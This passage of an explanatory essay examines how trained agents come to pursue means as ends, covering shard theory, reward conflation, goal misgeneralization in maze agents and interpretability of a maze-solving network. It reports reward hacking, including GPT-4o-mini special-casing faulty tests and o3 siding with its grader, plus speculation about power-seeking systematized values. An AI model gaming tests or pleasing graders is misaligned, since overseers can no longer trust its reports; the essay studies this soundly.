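If training has stopped, the estimate stays at 0.59 even after ten thousand useless keys, because nothing changes the parameters. A network with a memory might still adapt, like the recurrent slot-machine player that changed arms with its parameters frozen, but only if its training prepared it for such changes. Otherwise the error is permanent, though a few dozen more trips during training would have mostly corrected it.

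Correcting the prediction may also leave the habit in place. Some agents choose actions by looking up their value estimates, and these agents stop taking keys as the estimates fall. Others have a separate policy that learns from the estimates. While the key's estimate is still above zero, it keeps training the policy to take keys rather than do nothing. Once the estimate reaches zero, it stops changing the policy. The agent then continues to take keys even though it correctly predicts that they lead to nothing.

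Whether a prediction fades also depends on the learning rule. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) analyses linear transformers, simplified relatives of the networks behind language models, as systems that store associations between cues and outcomes. An error-correcting rule compares the outcome with the prediction, so the prediction shrinks by a constant fraction each time the cue appears without a reward. A Hebbian rule only adds up associations between things that occur together, so it can't extinguish a prediction, because an outcome of zero adds nothing. Letting the whole memory decay makes the response fade no matter which cue appears, so this is forgetting rather than extinction. These are proofs about idealized rules, and a full-sized language model may not follow any of them.

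In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) studied extinction in simulated robots that saw a T-shaped maze through a camera and chose actions from learned value estimates. Reaching the end of either arm gave a reward of 1, and for the first 300 trials, under red light, the left arm gave an extra 10. The researchers then changed the light to white and removed the extra reward. The robots kept going left for about 50 trials, and then their preference gradually faded. When the red light returned after 300 trials under white light, they promptly preferred the left arm again, although it still gave no extra reward.

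During extinction, the network had begun to represent the two lighting conditions differently, so it could keep the old values for one while learning new values for the other. This depended on the robot's store of past experiences, which it replayed while learning. Robots that could store only 150 experiences, instead of the usual 5,000, lost the preference faster and didn't regain it under red light. The normal robots lost it under red light too, but only after further unrewarded trials there. So someone who tested an agent in only one setting could conclude that training had removed a learned value when the agent had only learned not to act on it in that setting.

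In another maze, the robots learned to avoid an area that gave a punishment of 20. After the researchers switched the punishment off, robots that explored little kept detouring around the area. Because they stayed away, they didn't find out that it was safe, much as the mouse that takes 99% of keys rarely finds out what happens when it leaves one.

A mistaken prediction comes closest to a terminal value in an agent that plans. Suppose the mouse imagines several sequences of moves and picks the one whose final position has the highest estimated value. If its estimates were frozen and took no account of the seals, it would assign a value close to 1 to standing at a chest while holding a key. It might then find clever new routes to keys, carry one to a sealed chest and stay there. Even if its model of the maze correctly predicted that the chest wouldn't open, its choice would be the same, because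 it assigns the value to the position and not to the opening. We could equally well call this a false belief about future reward or a desire to stand by chests while holding keys.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

The mouse may also want keys for their own sake from the start, simply because nothing in training penalises this. Where chests are plentiful, a mouse that wants both keys and open chests can score the same as one that wants only open chests, so more training in such mazes can't favour either. A mouse that wanted only keys, however, would leave the chests shut and earn nothing.

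*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) predicts that, all else being equal, agents will tend to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. In these mazes both goals correlate equally with reward, so what the mouse learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

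Ngo and colleagues expect this bias to favour simple goals. "Take every key" is simpler than "take a key if there is still a chest to use it on", which requires keeping count. Similarly, they suggest that following instructions may be a simpler goal than following instructions in English. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, and in that case the simpler goal was the useful one. The bias can also favour the end over the means. Value estimates form near the chest first, so the mouse may come to want open chests before it wants keys.

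A goal learned like this could be a terminal value. Ngo and colleagues say that a network plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to a favoured outcome. They add that, strictly interpreted, "consistently" would mean pursuing the goal even when it isn't useful for anything else, so only terminal goals would count. Under this strict definition, a mouse that predicted where its moves would take it in order to reach keys it could never use would value keys terminally. Understanding the maze better would only make it better at collecting them. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that they are conjecturing that training produces such goals.

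If the mouse wants keys for their own sake from the beginning, then strictly speaking, no means has turned into an end. The designers see keys as a means to open chests, but the mouse may never have wanted them for that reason.

Distinguishing situations can weaken a mouse's desire for keys, but only if that desire reduces its reward. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that opens all the chests and then collects the leftover keys gets the same reward as one that stops after the last chest. Wanting keys reduces the reward only if it delays the mouse in reaching a chest. With a discount factor of 0.9, a five-step detour for a useless key reduces the value of the next chest by 41%.

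Even then, the correction may be small. Suppose that 1% of the training mazes offer such a detour and the mouse acts on its desire for keys half the time. By the same formula, the average push against the desire is 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.41, or about 0.001 per attempt. At the start of training, the average push towards taking keys was 0.125, more than a hundred times as large.

More varied training would include more situations that distinguish a means from its end. Ngo and colleagues agree that this would remove many accidental correlations, but they argue that some means are useful almost everywhere. Money, for example, is useful for most things, unlike keys, which are useful only in mazes with chests. Many real tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of tasks could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring resources.

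An agent could also respond to the distinguishing situations by learning exceptions. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a network might keep a goal that usually leads to reward and add narrow exceptions for the few cases where it doesn't. The mouse might learn to take every key except in mazes with many more keys than chests or, worse, except in mazes with the wall pattern the designers used for these tests. It would then pass the tests but still want keys everywhere else.

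An agent that kept training after deployment could learn from new situations, but it might learn too late. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent that learned to chop trees cut them all down before it could learn to leave some standing so the forest would grow back.

### When the reward pays for the means

So far, the reward has paid only for open chests. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask what happens if the reward function itself pays a little for the means. They write r for the reward that expresses what people really want, r̂ for the reward the agent trains on and V* for the value of each situation to an agent that behaves as well as possible. V* counts future reward relative to that agent's long-run average. The training reward conflates means and ends if

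c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

for some constant k, some positive c and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the reward, which doesn't affect which behaviour scores best. The important number is β, the degree of conflation. If β is close to 0, the agent is paid almost entirely for reaching ends, and if β is 1, it is paid entirely for having good prospects.

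Their main example has three states, which we can translate into keys and chests. A mouse without a key searches for one, earning 0 per step and finding a key with a small probability ε at each step. A mouse with a key earns −1 per step and can either keep the key or use it on a chest. When the chest is open, the mouse earns M and then starts searching again. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, the best policy is to use every key immediately, which earns about 0.97 per step on average. The worst is to find a key and hold it forever, which earns an average of −1.

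Now let β be 0.05. V* is about 97 higher for holding a key than for searching, because a mouse with a key is one step from the chest, and about 99 higher for opening a chest than for searching. The training reward becomes 0 for searching, about 3.9 for holding a key and still about 100 for opening a chest. A mouse that never uses its key now gets about 3.9 at every step, while one that opens chests averages only about 1 because it spends most of its time searching. With this small change, holding the key forever maximizes the training reward, even though it is the worst possible policy by the true reward.

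In this example, any β above about 0.02 has this effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their three-state setting, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. Some states must have a high reward but be impossible to visit often, and others must have good prospects and be easy to visit often, but have a reward well below average. An ordinary maze can meet both conditions, since an opened chest stays open and the mouse can hold a key indefinitely. Much depends on how the designer rewards the mouse for keys. A small reward for every step spent holding a key never runs out, whereas a small reward for each key picked up runs out when the keys do, and the mouse can still earn more by opening chests.

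Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps because this helps an agent learn faster. OpenAI trained an agent to race a boat and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride around the destination indefinitely.

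The same confusion can arise when a reward function is learned from people's choices. Suppose someone watches two short clips of the mouse and prefers the one where it picks up a key to the one where it steps onto bare floor, because the key will open a chest later. The standard way of learning from such comparisons assumes that people judge only the reward within each clip, so it assigns reward to picking up the key itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant, which means β is 1. Longer clips would contain more of the actual reward, so the learned reward would mix it with the value function.

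Reinforcement may have turned a means into an end in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key needed to finish the level. People had recognized being at the top of the ladder as progress, so the learned reward function rewarded it, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. One explanation is that finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can collect the reward for standing at the top of the ladder repeatedly.

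The match with the theory is loose. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which needn't be an exact mixture of reward and value. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists might ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward function rewards each minute of resistance, and a cured patient leaves, the AI gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

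In these cases, people have turned the means into an end before the agent learns anything. An agent that holds its key or stays on its ladder may do so from habit, because it predicts more reward, or because it has come to want to. The theorem covers only which policy earns the most training reward, so it can't tell us which explanation is right. If the agent does predict more reward, its prediction is correct, because the reward keeps coming.

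More training with the same reward would make this worse, because the better the agent gets at maximizing that reward, the more reliably it will hold on to its key. The designers have to change the reward, but they can still reward progress. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add such rewards without changing which policies are best. If we ignore discounting, the designers could give the mouse a reward of 5 when it picks up a key and subtract 5 when it uses or drops the key. The mouse would then get a quick reward for finding a key, but nothing more for holding it.

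## What does shard theory claim about how values form?

After training, the mouse could simultaneously have a habit of taking keys, a mistaken prediction that keys lead to reward, and a desire for open chests. Quintin Pope, a computer scientist, and Alex Turner think that reinforcement usually leaves a mixture like this. In 2022 they proposed shard theory, which holds that an agent's values are a collection of "shards", learned influences on its decisions that are each active only in certain situations. They first developed the theory for people, the only generally intelligent learners anyone could study, and then applied it to AI.

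### From a taste of juice to a plan

Shard theorists give the example of a baby who comes to want juice. They assume most of the circuits in the baby's brain start out nearly random. Its genes supply some reflexes and some simple reward circuits, including one that responds to sugar on the tongue. Genes could hardly supply a circuit that responds to juice itself, because the baby has to learn what juice is, and the concept won't form at a predictable place in its brain.

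At first the baby moves more or less at random. Eventually some juice gets into its mouth, the sugar sets off the reward circuit, and learning strengthens the computations that came before. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, suggests that such a circuit might follow a crude rule of strengthening whatever was active in the last 30 seconds but not before that. This rule would also strengthen some useless twitches, but they would cancel out over many attempts, like the mouse's spinning.

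The baby now tends to reach for a juice pouch when it sees one. This tendency has no effect when no pouch is in view, but it grows by combining with other tendencies. If crying happens to bring an adult with a pouch, the baby sees the pouch and reaches for it, and the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching.

Meanwhile the brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear next, which gives the child a model of the world that includes juice and kitchens. Once the juice shard draws on this model, the thought of juice can activate it. It can then steer the child toward a plan they have never tried, such as looking in a friend's fridge. According to the theory, most shards come to steer toward things in the world model, such as juice, rather than toward sensations or reward. Juice began as something that came before sugar, so a means may have turned into an end. To test this,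 we could convince the child that the juice has lost its taste and see whether they still want it. The theory doesn't clearly predict the result, because it allows some shards to steer toward sensations.

The child also has shards for toys and for adult attention, and different shards may favour different plans. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it does whatever made juice-getting plans more likely in the past, perhaps bringing back a memory of drinking juice. The shard itself doesn't have to plan. If remembering juice had never led to a plan for getting some, reinforcement would not have trained the shard to bring up the memory.

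An older child can also foresee how an experience would change what they want. Udell describes someone who dislikes their own egotism and has an offer from a top law school. Studying there would keep rewarding the egotism, so the person's other shards lead them to decline while those shards still have enough influence. Udell thinks most people avoid heroin for the same reason. Turner's robot that wouldn't press its own reward button reasoned this way too.

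This protection works only if the relevant shard is active when the decision is made. If someone offered the child a drug that made juice taste foul, the offer would bring juice to mind and activate the juice shard, which would count against accepting. A family move to a country where nobody sells juice might threaten the shard just as much without activating it.

### Claims about people and claims about networks

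In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, who wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with Ngo and Mindermann, divided shard theory into nine theses. One of them says that the theory is a good model of how people form values. Together with Pope and Turner's assumptions about the brain, it amounts to these claims about people:

- Most of the brain's circuits start out nearly random, and the brain learns both by prediction and by reinforcement.
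- Innate reward circuits respond mainly to simple signals such as sugar, so people have to learn their more complex values.
- Human values are the shards that this learning produces.

The other eight theses concern learning agents in general, including trained neural networks:

- The best way to understand an agent is as a set of shards.
- Shards mostly care about things in the agent's world model.
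- Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has taught them.
- The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent pursues.
- Shards that plan will take control from shards that only react.
- An agent's values depend heavily on the path its training took and fairly little on the network's architecture.
- Designers can reliably shape the final values by changing when they give reward.
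- Designers therefore don't have to treat goal misgeneralization as a problem of its own.

Shard theory could be wrong about people and right about neural networks, or the reverse. If people turned out to have an innate fear of death, a network that started from random parameters could still form shards. Or people might get their values as the theory describes, while language models, which learn from text before any reinforcement, get theirs in some other way. Chan notes that being wrong about people would still damage the theory, since people inspired it.

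Some of the claims about networks could also be true without the others. Few researchers doubt that training can depend on its path. For example, an agent that starts with low reward estimates for every action and always takes the one with the highest estimate will forever repeat the first route that earns it any reward. The claim that designers could use this to choose an agent's values is much more controversial. Chan pointed to small networks that learned a kind of clock arithmetic from identical data but arrived at different internal solutions only because their random starting parameters differed. The solutions also varied with architecture, as one type of network used three to five frequencies to do the sums and another used up to 50. These are methods of calculation, not values, but they give some reason to doubt that values would be easier to control.

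### Are human values innate?

In *The Heritability of Human Values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued against shard theory's account of human values, which he regards as a version of the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with their genetic differences. Miller cites an analysis of 2,748 twin studies, which found that heritability averaged 0.49 across 17,804 traits and that the family home usually had little effect. Political values are about 40% heritable, and tastes in food and moral attitudes are also heritable.

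Pope replied that he would have guessed about 50% himself. The theory is about how genes influence values, and they can do so through the reward circuits, which can vary between people. If one child's genes make sugar more rewarding, that child will form a stronger juice shard, so a liking for juice will be heritable even though every child had to learn it. Miller also argued that learned values should become less heritable with age, whereas heritability tends to rise. Pope answered that reward circuits go on shaping a person throughout life.

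So Miller's figures don't count much against the theory, and some readers of his essay said heritability couldn't support his conclusion. When Miller asked one of them for a better measure of genetic influence, the reader couldn't offer one.

Miller's argument about evolution is harder to dismiss. Pope and Turner doubt that genes can specify a fear of death, because genes can't locate the concept of death in a learned world model. Miller points out that evolution built hearts and retinas without first inspecting a finished one. Pope answers that it is especially difficult to connect an innate circuit to something the brain has learned. This may be a real constraint, but it leaves open how many values genes could influence indirectly.

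Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for AI safety, suggests how disgust might combine innate and learned parts. The facial expression and the feeling are innate, while the concept of disgust and most of the situations that provoke it are learned. He thinks learned predictions of disgust feed into an innate system that also responds directly to tastes and smells.

ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, finds that shard theory fits well with conditioning, in which animals and people learn responses tied to particular cues, but neglects the influence of higher-level thought. A child who reads that juice rots teeth might stop drinking it at home, at school and at friends' houses, without a bad experience in any of those places. Udell mentions a similar gap. People get better over their lives at working out which of their actions were mistakes, but an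 innate reward circuit has no access to this improved understanding.

### Would capable agents pick up other goals?

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) applies the theory to an AI. The designers reward an agent for approaching diamonds until it has a strong diamond shard. Once the agent can reflect on itself, it avoids changes that would lead to fewer diamonds.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objected that an agent trained only to approach diamonds would never learn to think, so its designers would have to put it in environments where thinking helps it get reward. Reward there would strengthen whatever makes it a better thinker, which might include goals such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Its interest in diamonds could also split into a liking for glittering things, for stones cut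 in a certain style and for being near diamonds. All these goals would be present when the agent began to reflect, and Soares saw no reason to expect the goal of having diamonds to prevail over the others.

This is another way for means to become ends. Understanding the world helps an agent find diamonds, and if Soares is right, the agent may come to want understanding for its own sake, much as a curious person does.

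Turner replied that if an agent decides mainly by how many diamonds will result, it will reject new values that would lead to fewer diamonds. That follows, but Soares doubts that training would produce such an agent. Turner did not expect the agent to care only about diamonds. He added a note to his proposal saying that he wasn't trying to build an agent that maximizes only diamonds, which he thought would be extremely hard.

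### How much does the theory predict?

Critics have also complained that shard theory rules out too little. Chan noted that it had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. It didn't specify how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines their bids, either. Another critic thought it mostly restated what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that networks are collections of rules of thumb. Turner answered that those researchers picture many shallow statistical functions, while he means rules of thumb that link up and gradually build intelligence.

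Based on shard theory, Udell expects a simple agent to come to value many of the things that went along with reward in training, provided it can represent them. On rival views, it would come to value just one of them, or would pursue reward itself. But Udell thought the theory would probably fail, as most ambitious research programmes do. Turner later said he had become tired of arguing for it and had turned to experiments, partly because he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems form several shards for different situations. He then reported evidence of this in a network trained to solve mazes.

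Language models are a more difficult case. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, an online discussion, one participant says that the theory describes the decisions of current models fairly well but is dangerously incomplete. It doesn't rule out that a smarter system will become more coherent, or that it will form an accurate concept of reward and pursue that. Turner conceded in 2025 that language models may pick up reward-seeking from their training text, which leaves less for shard theory to explain. A model that already has such motives available doesn't have to build them from crude reflexes, as the baby does.

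Højmark and colleagues measured a growing tendency in o3 to side with its grader. This counts against the thesis that reward is a poor guide to what an agent pursues, at least for that model. A defender could say that o3 had formed a shard for pleasing graders, which is active wherever the model expects one. But if any motive counts as a shard, however widely it applies, the theory rules out almost nothing. Shard theorists would make a firmer prediction if they specified in advance where such a motive should stop being active.

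It is also unclear whether a value is a single thing. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes a friendship shard that grows out of rewards such as a friend's smile. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), tsvibt argues that no one piece of brain, concept or plan makes up a human value. Someone who meets an old friend may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades because their old ways of spending time together have become unfamiliar. If values are spread out like this, a person could lose one without a competing shard overriding it, because they had stopped doing the things that sustained it.

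### What reflection does to a bundle of shards

Udell thinks moral philosophy is a kind of bargaining among shards to find a common rule that gives each shard what it favours in the situations where it is active. In situations where no shard is active, the rule could recommend anything. If the shards bargained perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as if it were maximizing a single blended utility function, in which even a weak shard might have a small weight.

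The bargaining may not be fair, however. A shard that plans can keep the agent away from situations that activate its rivals. Someone who wants to be healthy may take a route home that avoids the sweet shop, so the liking for sweets never gets its reward. Chan gives a toy model in which each shard has a score, and the agent follows a shard with a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Two shards that both score 0 each get their way half the time. If further rewards raise the planning shard's score to 3 and the other stays at 0, the other's share falls to

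1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 5%

although nothing has weakened it.

Soares thinks the outcome depends on details nobody knows how to predict. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but some of them could order a nuclear strike. Someone who noticed this about themselves might start caring about distant people as much as nearby ones, or might decide that nearby people matter less than they had thought. The stronger feeling doesn't always win either, because a faint unease about mocking one's opponents can override a strong enjoyment of it.

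In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes one direction that reflection might take. Systematization means coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Utilitarians, for instance, begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Someone who once valued honesty as an end may then come to value it only as a means, for its effects, and start lying when a lie would help.

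Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, which he calls conservatism. Training pushes neural networks somewhat toward both, since it favours simple solutions but changes parameters only in small steps. He suggests that an AI which valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might systematize these values into the goal of gaining power over the world. It would still investigate things, but only when knowledge gave it more power.

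One commenter objected that an agent has no reason to do this. An agent that cares about Alice and Bob and plans on the scale of countries may aim for a stronger economy as a shortcut, but it will still care about the economy only for their sake. On this view, people who lose sight of their original values have made a mistake. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to act on. Two moral rules may conflict with no procedure for deciding between them, and a broader value supplies one. Another commenter asked why the agent couldn't follow whichever rule feels stronger at the time, as people usually do.

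Ngo's reply is convincing for values that often conflict and have to be justified to others, but a liking for play seldom raises questions that need a theory to answer. He admits that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their tastes in food. He also expects AIs to systematize less than people do, because larger networks have less need for simplicity, and he accepts that the whole account is very speculative.

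A minor value could also disappear because of the complexity it adds. Suppose an agent has ten values and nine of them become instances of one broad value. The tenth now accounts for a disproportionate share of the complexity, and Ngo thinks further training might discard it. This is most likely if the value hardly ever affects what the agent does. If a liking for play adds at most 2 to the case for a plan, and a liking for work always adds at least 3 to the case against, deleting the liking for play changes no decision and loses no reward, but if it sometimes adds 4, deleting it would change the agent's behaviour.

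A liking for play that seldom conflicts with anything is therefore fairly safe from deliberate reflection, but training may remove it for the same reason. It would be more likely to survive training if it sometimes determined what the agent did, and if it was active when the agent made decisions about its own future training.

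## Have artificial agents been seen to pursue a means for its own sake?

The mouse that collects keys is a real trained agent. In 2021 Langosco and colleagues trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The mouse went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally, while there were still chests to open, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach keys it already had, which the game shows as icons in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers don't say how often this happened, but agents trained from different random starting points behaved consistently. Average reward was much lower in the key-rich mazes than in training.

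According to Langosco and colleagues, the mouse learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this may be easier to learn than the intended goal, because a mouse that aims at keys succeeds more often than one that aims only at opening chests.

### Desire, habit or mistake

The mouse clearly pursued keys beyond the point where they were useful. It's less clear that it valued them.

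The mouse may just have had a habit of walking to any key in view, which nothing in training discouraged. The habit would have to be flexible, since the mouse reached keys in mazes it had never seen. But the icons fit this explanation well, because a mouse drawn to anything that looks like a key would do what this one did. A mouse that wanted to own keys already had the ones the icons stood for, and a mouse that wanted open chests should have gone and used those keys.

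Or the mouse may have wanted only open chests and misjudged how many keys it needed. At least one chest was still shut at the time, so it can't have missed that the chests had run out, but it may have missed that there were fewer chests than keys. Noticing this takes counting, which the mouse never needed in training and may not have learned. In that case, the surplus keys were still a means to opening chests.

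The obvious next test is a maze with keys and no chests, but neither Langosco and colleagues nor the 2025 study described below tried it. In the 2025 version of the game, the episode ends as soon as the mouse has opened every chest it can, so we can't see whether it would keep collecting keys. I think the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement can produce an agent that competently pursues a means too far, but weak evidence that the agent wants the means for its own sake.

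CoinRun raises the same question, because going right was the agent's means of reaching the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that ignored the coin and always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent was hardly better at finding coins. It may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was in view behind the agent.

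### How many counterexamples training needs

If the mouse collects surplus keys because training never discouraged it, adding some key-rich mazes to the training should help. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a similar maze game with cheese in the top right corner, they made the region where the cheese could appear larger and larger, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

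*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this with keys and chests. The researchers trained simulated mice for 400 million steps on different mixtures of ordinary mazes, which had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing mazes, which had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing mazes was 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100%. The researchers then tested every mouse on distinguishing mazes.

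The researchers suspected that the mice would pursue a proxy goal, which they describe as a reward for collecting keys as well as for opening chests, though they never trained the mice on this reward. A low score in a key-rich maze could mean that a mouse was pursuing keys or that it was lost, so they counted the keys each mouse carried. The mice that scored badly in key-rich mazes tended to carry more keys, and they still did well in ordinary mazes.

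When the researchers drew mazes at random from a fixed mixture, the mice collected too many keys unless about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing ones. The threshold depends on the task. In another game, where the mouse has to find cheese that usually lies on a dish, about 1% was enough.

A mouse can train on thousands of mazes that contain useless keys and still not learn to leave the keys alone. One of the study's theorems helps to explain why. Suppose we scale the rewards so that the total for any maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that plays ordinary mazes perfectly and earns nothing in key-rich ones then falls short of the best possible average by at most the share of mazes that are key-rich. If that share is 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.01, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average can stop at such a policy. The theorem shows that this policy exists, but it doesn't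 show that training will find it.

The actual penalty for taking a useless key is usually much smaller than this. Both studies used a discount factor of 0.999, rather than the 0.9 in the earlier examples, so a ten-step detour reduces the value of the next chest by only about 1%. In the 2025 game, opening a chest on the 128th and last step instead of the first reduces its value by only 12%. The mouse loses far more if time runs out before it reaches the chest. So most of the pressure against collecting surplus keys must come from mazes where the detours leave the mouse short of time.

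### Looking for the mazes where the mouse does badly

A training program can search for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, instead of drawing mazes at random. This shortfall is called the mouse's regret. The study proves that if a policy can observe the whole maze and keeps its worst-case regret close to the minimum, it will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of mazes.

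The researchers tried two ways of doing this. The first stores 4,096 high-regret mazes and replays them during training. The second also makes slightly altered copies of those mazes, so one key-rich maze can lead to many more. To find the best possible score in a maze, a program checked 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests.

With this exact figure and the altered copies, the mice avoided over-collecting at every nonzero share of key-rich mazes the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. If the alterations could turn an ordinary maze into a key-rich one, the original mixture didn't have to contain any.

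Nobody can calculate the best possible score for most real tasks, so the researchers also tried a more realistic estimate, the highest score the mouse had ever achieved in that maze. This worked badly with keys and chests, and the method with altered copies did worse than drawing mazes at random. They point out that a mouse is unlikely to get a high score by luck when there are few chests. Its best score in a key-rich maze therefore stays low, which makes it look as if the mouse has little left to gain there. The simulated robots that kept avoiding a harmless area had a similar problem.

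An agent can therefore keep pursuing a means when it is no longer useful, even if training includes many cases where it is useless. In this game, making keys worth collecting in 95% of mazes would probably have been enough to produce a mouse that collects too many. Regret-based training can prevent this, but only if there is a way to detect that the mouse should be doing better.

Longer training helps, but not always enough. In the game with the dish, mice trained on a random mixture with 0.1% distinguishing mazes gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. When such mazes were rarer, mice trained for even 1.5 billion steps did worse than mice trained for 200 million with most of the regret-based methods.

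How conspicuous something is also matters. The network receives the maze as a stack of layers, and the researchers deliberately showed the dish on six layers and the cheese on one. When they showed each on a single layer, all the methods performed fairly well, even with few distinguishing mazes. The dish was never a means to the cheese, but the same bias could lead an agent to pursue a conspicuous means over a less conspicuous end.

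These results don't show what the successful mice wanted. They may have stopped wanting surplus keys, or they may have learned an exception for mazes with few chests. Mice trained only on key-rich mazes did poorly in ordinary ones, which may mean that training fitted them to one kind of maze rather than giving them a general desire for open chests. But they may also have lacked the skills to find scarce keys.

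### Inside a maze-solving network

Behaviour alone fits too many explanations, so some researchers have looked inside a trained network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a simulated mouse through a maze to cheese. Turner, one of the researchers, reported evidence of several shards in this same network. During training, the cheese always lay in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner of the maze, so heading for that corner was a good means of reaching the cheese.

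When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two, and tried to predict the choice from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes divided. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

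The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese if it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. The two distances can differ because walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. If the mouse had a single goal and disliked long walks, its choices would also be predictable from distances, but the straight-line distance shouldn't matter once the steps are accounted for. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. They found mostly the same pattern in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

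The researchers then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns the picture into a move. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese wherever the researchers put it.

To check that the mouse used this information, the researchers replaced the activations of these 11 channels with ones recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry information about where the cheese is, along with some other information.

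The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one point on one of the cheese channels to a high value, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

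This is better evidence about an agent's goals than the key-collecting, because the researchers intervened on the mechanism. The mouse probably detects the cheese even when it heads for the corner, since its own channels register where the cheese is. It seems to have kept a pull towards the corner that competes with its pull towards cheese, although the corner was only ever useful for finding cheese.

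That fits shard theory's claim that different influences take over in different situations. It doesn't show that the influences bid for plans, or that the mouse plans at all. The researchers identified circuits for the cheese but not for the corner, so they didn't show how the network represents the corner, which is the former means. A similar study of the key-collecting mouse could look for a channel that tracks whether any chests will be left over. If the network computes this and the mouse takes useless keys anyway, it would be harder to explain the behaviour as a mistake.

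### Strengthening the reasoning behind an act

A language model writes out some of its reasoning, so researchers can check whether training strengthens the reasoning as well as the act. In August 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Turner and a colleague tried this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* by testing whether a model could learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheated.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems and tests for its code. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the faulty one, which the researchers count as a hack. They told the model to pass the tests even if that took special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time.

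They then built a training set of honest solutions. They sampled ten answers to each problem to find honest ones, used another language model to remove any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand, which turned up two or three hacks the other model had missed. This left 146 examples. Finally, they removed the instruction to pass the tests and trained the model on its own honest answers, including the reasoning.

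After training, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same sort of honest examples with the instruction left in place made it hack less.

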